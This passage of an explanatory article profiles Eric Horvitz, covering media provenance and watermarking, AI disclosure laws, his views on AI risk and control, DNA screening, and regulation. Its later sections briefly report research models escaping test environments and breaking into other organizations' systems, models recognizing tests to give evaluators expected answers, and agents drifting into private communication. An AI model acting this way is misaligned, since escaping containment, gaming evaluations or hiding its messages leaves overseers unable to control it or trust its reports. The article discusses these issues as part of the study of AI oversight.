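|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | A signed manifest travels with the file | Shows the signer, the stated history and any later change | A screenshot or an upload can remove it |
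| Invisible watermark | A faint pattern in the image or sound carries an identifier | Survives many ordinary edits | Detection can fail, and skilled attackers can remove or forge the pattern |
| Fingerprint | Software computes a compact code and looks for it in a database | Finds copies after small changes | Different files can share a code, and large databases are expensive |

The authors then considered how the methods could work together. They imagined a file that a secure online service had created, signed and protected in all three ways, and worked through what a checker might find after various attacks and errors. For example, the manifest might be intact, missing or inconsistent with the file, while the watermark might be readable or not. Of the 60 combinations of results they listed, 20 gave high confidence that the file was an exact copy of the one its maker had signed.

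In 16 of the 20 combinations, the manifest is still attached and matches the file. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored copy that matches. None of the 20 depends on a fingerprint.

The Decoder called these results "sobering", but 20 out of 60 is not a success rate, because the researchers counted the possible outcomes without measuring how often each one occurs. They expect most files to fail the check for now because few have manifests.

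The four watermark cases support linking a watermark to signed provenance. The watermark survives when someone strips the manifest, and the recovered manifest provides certainty that a watermark alone cannot, as long as the hash still matches. If a platform has compressed the photograph of the flood, the watermark may lead back to the newspaper's manifest, but the check will give only low confidence. The proposal recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. The watermark will therefore help ordinary viewers less than the proposal suggests, unless platforms also sign the copies they make.

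#### Reversal attacks

The report also examines attacks that use the labels to mislead viewers. An attacker can make a real photograph look fake by using an AI tool to change a trivial detail. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture, but a website that reduces this record to an "AI" label will lead viewers to doubt the whole image. An attacker can also make a fake look real by replacing its record with a false claim that it came from a camera.

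The first attack requires no false statements in the manifest, so better cryptography cannot stop it. The recommended defense is to show viewers which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original. To counter the second attack, the coalition has to keep its list of trusted signers up to date and remove signers whose keys are no longer safe. Both defenses depend on companies designing clear displays and responding quickly, and on viewers looking beyond the label.

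#### Offline cameras

The 60 combinations assume that a secure online service made and signed the file. Young and colleagues' most serious warning is that a conventional offline camera cannot provide the same confidence, because whoever controls the camera may be able to interfere with the software that writes the manifest. The manifest could then contain false statements and still have a valid signature.

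Ordinary computers are the hardest devices to secure, since their owners can change almost any program on them. Current phones are more secure because they can detect some tampering and isolate the signing software. For cameras, the authors want a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the device cannot alter. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a certificate record how secure the signing device was, though the coalition has not decided how websites should show this to viewers.

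Horvitz originally planned to certify real photographs from the camera onward, but the strongest results apply to media that a company such as Microsoft generates and signs in its own data centers. A person recording an atrocity with an old phone and no internet connection may have no secure way to sign the video. The authors recognize this problem and worry that viewers who get used to signatures will start to distrust authentic recordings without them.

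### Adoption and privacy

Even a perfect signature doesn't help viewers who never see it. In February 2026 the authors made an image with Microsoft Designer, which attached a C2PA manifest, and posted it on five platforms. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed the credential automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared only after the person posting the image chose to add one. The test used only one image, but voluntary labels are of little use against someone who intends to deceive.

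According to The Decoder, Horvitz did not commit Microsoft to following the report's advice across its own products when MIT Technology Review asked. A written statement said that product teams would act on the findings. Horvitz described the work as self-regulation and acknowledged that it was also meant to improve Microsoft's reputation. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not work on the study, said that widespread adoption would make deceiving the public "significantly harder", although governments and other skilled attackers could still get around it. That seems a fair estimate, but widespread adoption has yet to happen.

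A signature that identifies a photographer could also expose that person to retaliation, coercion or tracking, as Microsoft Research acknowledges. Its cryptographers have released a prototype that would let people check a file without learning who signed it. Horvitz had already asked in 2022 for watermarks that allow anonymous publication. But a signature is useful mainly because viewers know and trust the signer, so an anonymous one gives them less reason to trust the file. A news organization could reduce this problem by signing in its own name for a photographer it knows, but someone working alone in a dangerous place would not have that option.

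### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

Lawmakers have started to require some of these methods. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form. Organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the same applies to AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. Companies with generators already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to add the marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

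A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the code's approach as multi-layered, with digitally signed metadata as one layer. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. They include Google, as Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

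California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU rules. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers of generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and audio file, offer users a visible one, and run a free public tool that detects their system's output. The state can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Large online platforms must start displaying provenance data on January 1, 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders must offer it in new devices from 2028.

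Some of these requirements go beyond what the technology can do. The California law requires disclosures to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues reply that novices can already remove visible marks and that skilled attackers can remove the best invisible ones. The law applies only "to the extent technically feasible", so companies do not have to do the impossible, but the public may still expect marks that last.

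Two other provisions conflict with the study's advice more directly. The free detection tool could help attackers learn how a watermark works, so the study recommends extra safeguards before companies open such tools to everyone. The law also covers data that meets any widely adopted standard, without requiring a signature, so platforms may display ordinary camera metadata, which anyone can edit.

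The state senate voted 33 to 1 for SB 1000, a bill to change the law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The version pending in August would have extended the law to smaller AI systems, dropped the visible disclosure and replaced the detection tool with one for verifying disclosures. Morgan Lewis advised companies to check the bill's status before relying on the August rules.

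Young and colleagues want lawmakers to raise their demands gradually, as the methods improve. Microsoft has an interest in that advice, since it must obey these laws and helped create the standard they favor. The technical objections are still well founded, but voluntary action has not stopped platforms from removing manifests. A new California rule could matter more for the newspaper's flood photograph than a better watermark. From January 2027, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets a widely adopted standard, to the extent technically feasible.

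## What does Horvitz think about the risks and regulation of advanced AI?

Horvitz thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and he wants laws that stop companies from deploying powerful systems without due diligence. In 2015 he said he did not expect people to lose control of AI, but in 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has been optimistic about the benefits throughout, and he wanted researchers to study the dangers even when he thought them remote.

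### The 2008–09 panel

In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Horvitz commissioned a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. One group examined popular fears about where the research might lead, another looked at nearer-term problems, and a third covered ethics and law. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

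Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was skeptical about a large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel's first group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. But the panelists wanted more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could judge how likely one was.

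The reassurance depended partly on AI's slow progress, which Horvitz and Selman said AI scientists themselves found somewhat disappointing. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years after the panel, he wrote, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. The second group's concerns have held up better. It worried about malicious software that would learn about people over long periods and then secretly act against them.

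### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz thought many of the panel's questions needed more than one set of meetings, so in early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year program to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. Under the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a standing committee recruits a new panel every five years to assess how AI is affecting people and society. The first two panels reported in 2016 and 2021, and AI100 has promised a third report for 2026. It also created the AI Index, an annual survey of progress in the field.

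In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) suggested 18 topics for the study, including the loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what could make it less likely. He left those questions open, but he expected delays in putting useful AI to work to remain a bigger problem than the concerns some people had raised. He also asked whether premature anxiety could slow or stop valuable research, so he seems at that stage to have regarded the fear of AI as a risk too.

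### From "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen" to the extinction statement

Horvitz made his firmest prediction in January 2015, in a video marking an award for his research. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quotes him on the prospect of losing control of some machine intelligences: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to be "very proactive" in how they put AI to use. His prediction therefore depends on people taking precautions, which they will do only if they take the danger seriously.

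That September he and Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating the loss of control of AI even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future", according to *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* (Linn, 2015). In July 2017 Horvitz called for people who disagreed about superintelligence to talk to each other, and for engineers who knew about security and failsafe design to help.

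Yet in November 2017 he told The Spinoff that such long-term questions were "getting way too much attention right now". He saw no reason why powerful intelligences would be malevolent. This addresses only the weakest version of the worry, because a system without malice can still be dangerous if it pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Horvitz's 2014 memo had described the fear in roughly those terms.

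In August 2022 Horvitz began seeing what an early version of GPT-4 could do. Horvitz (2024) writes in *A Moment in Time for AI* that its behavior made him feel experts outside the company should see it too. He got permission to share the confidential model with people from many disciplines and published their views as the *AI Anthology*.

In March 2023 he also published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* with Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and other Microsoft researchers. They gave GPT-4 new problems in fields such as mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and argued that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities at about the human level. They also found that it planned poorly and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, and they admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders could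 not repeat the tests on the same early version, and Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, so the paper was better evidence of how much the model impressed its testers than of how close it was to human intelligence.

Horvitz signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which addresses the risk of extinction from AI. The published list of signatories includes his name and Microsoft title, as well as those of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The one-sentence statement gives no probability and does not distinguish between an AI that escapes control and a person who uses AI to kill, so Horvitz's signature does not show which worried him more.

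*Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) is more specific. Its four authors all lead or have led the One Hundred Year Study. The paper sets out ten priorities, from basic science and jobs to diplomacy with authoritarian governments. The last is catastrophic outcomes, with two possibilities named: pathogens designed with AI and an irrevocable loss of human control. The paper calls for laws to block the deployment of powerful systems that fail to meet standards of due diligence. This was a change from 2009, when Horvitz's panel wanted to explain to the public why it was comfortable.

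The change is real but easy to exaggerate. Horvitz's June 2024 essay lists biosecurity, media integrity, fairness, reliability and privacy among the recognized risks of AI, but does not mention losing control of it. In February 2026 he told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI would change the "trajectory of human existence", and predicted cures or long-term treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's within the current generation's lifetime. One student told The Stanford Daily that the talk was a welcome change from Silicon Valley's alarmism (*Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence*, 2026).

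### "A narrowing window to understand AI"

In June 2026 Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science*. They argued that people are losing their grasp of how AI works while AI is learning more about people. In their view, partial understanding is enough if it lets people oversee AI and catch problems before they become too deeply embedded to undo, so people don't need to understand every parameter of a model.

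#### AI designs AI

According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, Horvitz and West wrote that AI systems are now designing and refining other AI systems in "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". People can see that a new system performs better but may not be able to explain why.

The premise is true in a weak sense, because AI already helps to build AI. But "recursive" covers a wide range, from a model that writes code for a researcher to one that chooses the experiments and judges the results. People lose track of the reasons for design choices only toward the second end of that range. The basic problem also arises without automated research. In 2024 Horvitz called much of the detailed operation of generative models a mystery, even though people had designed them.

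Interpretability researchers have made some progress in working out what the internal parts of a network do. Horvitz's 2024 essay cites one team that located and edited factual associations inside a GPT model. But finding where a model stores a fact falls far short of explaining why it chose one plan over another. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, adds that engineers who cannot explain a particular output can still describe the data, the error rates and the tests. They could still do so when research is automated, provided that somebody keeps the records and has time to read them.

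Horvitz and West propose that systems that contribute to their own development should also produce explanations for people to examine. But they warn in the same editorial that models may learn to recognize a test and give the answer the evaluators expect. A model could do the same with an explanation, so reviewers would need an independent way to check it, such as using the explanation to predict what the system will do in a new case and then running that case.

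#### AI agents drift away from human language

The second premise is about large groups of AI agents that exchange messages. Horvitz and West think the agents' communication could move away from the language and patterns of reasoning that people use, until only the agents would understand it. They want researchers to study these groups closely and encourage forms of communication that people can follow.

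This premise is more of a forecast than the first. It could plausibly come true if developers reward agents only for finishing a task quickly, because a compressed private code may then work better than full sentences. But agents built on language models start out with human language, and a company can require them to keep using it and can log what they write. The likely obstacle is that readable messages may be slower. Readable messages can also be dishonest, so preventing drift would preserve only one of the things that oversight needs.

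#### AI knows people better than they know it

Agents that stay with a person for months can build a detailed picture of their habits and motives. Horvitz and West write that this may include "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging". This is the oldest of Horvitz's three concerns. The 2009 panel raised it in connection with malware, and in his 2014 memo he asked what would happen to democracy when someone could train a system to change people's votes by stealth.

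The comparison is a little loose because it uses "understand" in two senses. An AI system "understands" a person if it can predict what the person will want or do. People who say they do not understand AI usually mean that they cannot explain its inner workings, though they can often predict a familiar chatbot quite well. The practical worry remains, because an AI system only needs to predict people to be able to manipulate them.

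The imbalance is also partly between people. United Nations University argues that those who design and control AI systems gain a power most people lack, to understand and override decisions. It also points out that human institutions were opaque long before AI. On this view, a user's problem may be more that a company knows too much about them than that "AI" does, and privacy law could address part of it without any advance in interpretability.

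#### Does the window close?

Even if all three premises hold, the window narrows only if AI becomes harder to understand more quickly than the tools for understanding it improve. Horvitz and West give reasons to expect this, but the tools could improve more quickly instead, because AI can also help researchers study AI.

They also fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI" as it becomes a routine part of life. This less technical warning may be the stronger one, because better interpretability tools would not help much if nobody cared to use them. Liu (2026), in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, a Chinese news report on the editorial, infers that people must monitor what AI systems do and also notice how the systems are reshaping their own goals and judgment.

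Much of the current ignorance about AI comes from secrecy. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which research models escaped their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what had happened. The companies could reduce this ignorance by giving outsiders more access.

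In 2024, Horvitz and his co-authors called for more openness from the organizations that build the largest models. They wanted university researchers to have the data, computing power and models to work on problems "when they first arise rather than when it is too late". They also called for incentives to keep professors and promising students from leaving for industry. Public money for university research is therefore part of his case for safety, since independent scientists need funding to study AI systems and check them.

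### Screening DNA orders

Horvitz's most practical work on catastrophic risk concerns biology. He led the project behind *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), which appeared in *Science* on October 2. The researchers found that AI tools could help dangerous proteins get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Jon Arizti Sanz, a biosecurity researcher at the Broad Institute who was not involved, told The Tech (2025) that the paper was one of the first to offer "really clear evidence" of the problem.

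The team followed a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says the confidential project began in late 2023. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on a fix, which went to DNA synthesis companies worldwide. The team released a preprint on the process and results in December 2024, partly ending the secrecy well before the *Science* paper came out.

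Publication raised a second problem, because the data other scientists would need to check the results could also help an attacker. The researchers left the sensitive material out of the paper and placed it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that reviews each request and gives approved researchers access according to how hazardous the material is. Microsoft says the project also led to a modified form of peer review. The arrangement slows independent checking and gives a small group power over who may do it. Those drawbacks seem acceptable here, but the arrangement would be a bad model for research whose main danger is embarrassment to a company.

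A fix protects only the suppliers that install it. On June 3, 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) described as a rare point of agreement. A day later, Microsoft called for stronger safeguards and closer cooperation between governments, industry and scientists, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*.

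### What Horvitz said about regulation in June 2025

Horvitz's best-known remark on regulation was misattributed to him. In June 2025, the Trump administration was proposing to ban US states from regulating AI for ten years. On June 22, The Guardian's *Trump's plan to ban US states from AI regulation* (2025) reported that Horvitz had warned the ban would "hold us back". The newspaper corrected the story on June 24, but copies of the first version remain online.

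The Guardian's corrected story, *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*, gives more of what Horvitz said at an AAAI meeting the week before. He told scientists to speak to government agencies, especially any "making statements about 'no regulation, this is going to hold us back'". He was voicing opponents' view that regulation would hold everyone back. The first version of the story presented this as his own criticism of the ban.

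His actual view was that guidance, regulation and controls are "part of advancing the field". He warned against "bumper stickers that say no regulation because it's going to slow us down", and added, "It can speed us up done properly." The Guardian's first version also quoted him as saying that bans "could be at odds with making good progress", but the newspaper removed that quotation without explaining what he was referring to.

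Horvitz defended regulation in general, but in the corrected remarks he did not say whether it should come from the states or from Washington. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, told The Guardian that the company supported "federal preemption on frontier models", meaning that national rules on the safety and security of the most capable models would replace state ones. He wanted states to still be able to act in areas they had traditionally governed. The Guardian also cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft was lobbying for the ten-year ban along with Google, Meta and Amazon.

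A person can consistently support both good regulation and a single national rulebook. But the proposed ban risked bringing the two into conflict, because if Congress blocked state laws before passing a federal one, there might be no regulation.

A year later, the lack of federal rules had become a problem for Microsoft as well. Brad Smith, the company's president, complained to Fortune (2026) that export controls were the government's only regulatory tool for AI models. He wanted officials to avoid being "heavy-handed" but to have enough authority to do what was necessary. Horvitz's 2024 proposal sounds stricter, since it calls for a law that would let someone stop a company from deploying AI without due diligence. How strict it would be in practice depends on who sets the standard and who decides whether a company has met it, which he and his co-authors did not specify. Their proposed condition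 applies to deployment, which is different from a pause in development.

Horvitz does not think that AI companies can ensure safety alone. Asked at Stanford in February 2026 about open questions in safety assessment, he said that at some point the companies producing the models "become like electric power companies". The Stanford Daily took him to mean that they cannot guarantee safety in every use of their product. They cannot, for example, if a hospital installs a model and never tests it on its own patients, a failure he warned about in the same talk. But the comparison could also let the companies off too lightly, because a model, unlike electricity, can choose where to go next. In the incidents Holz describes, models broke into other organizations' systems while their own developers were testing them.
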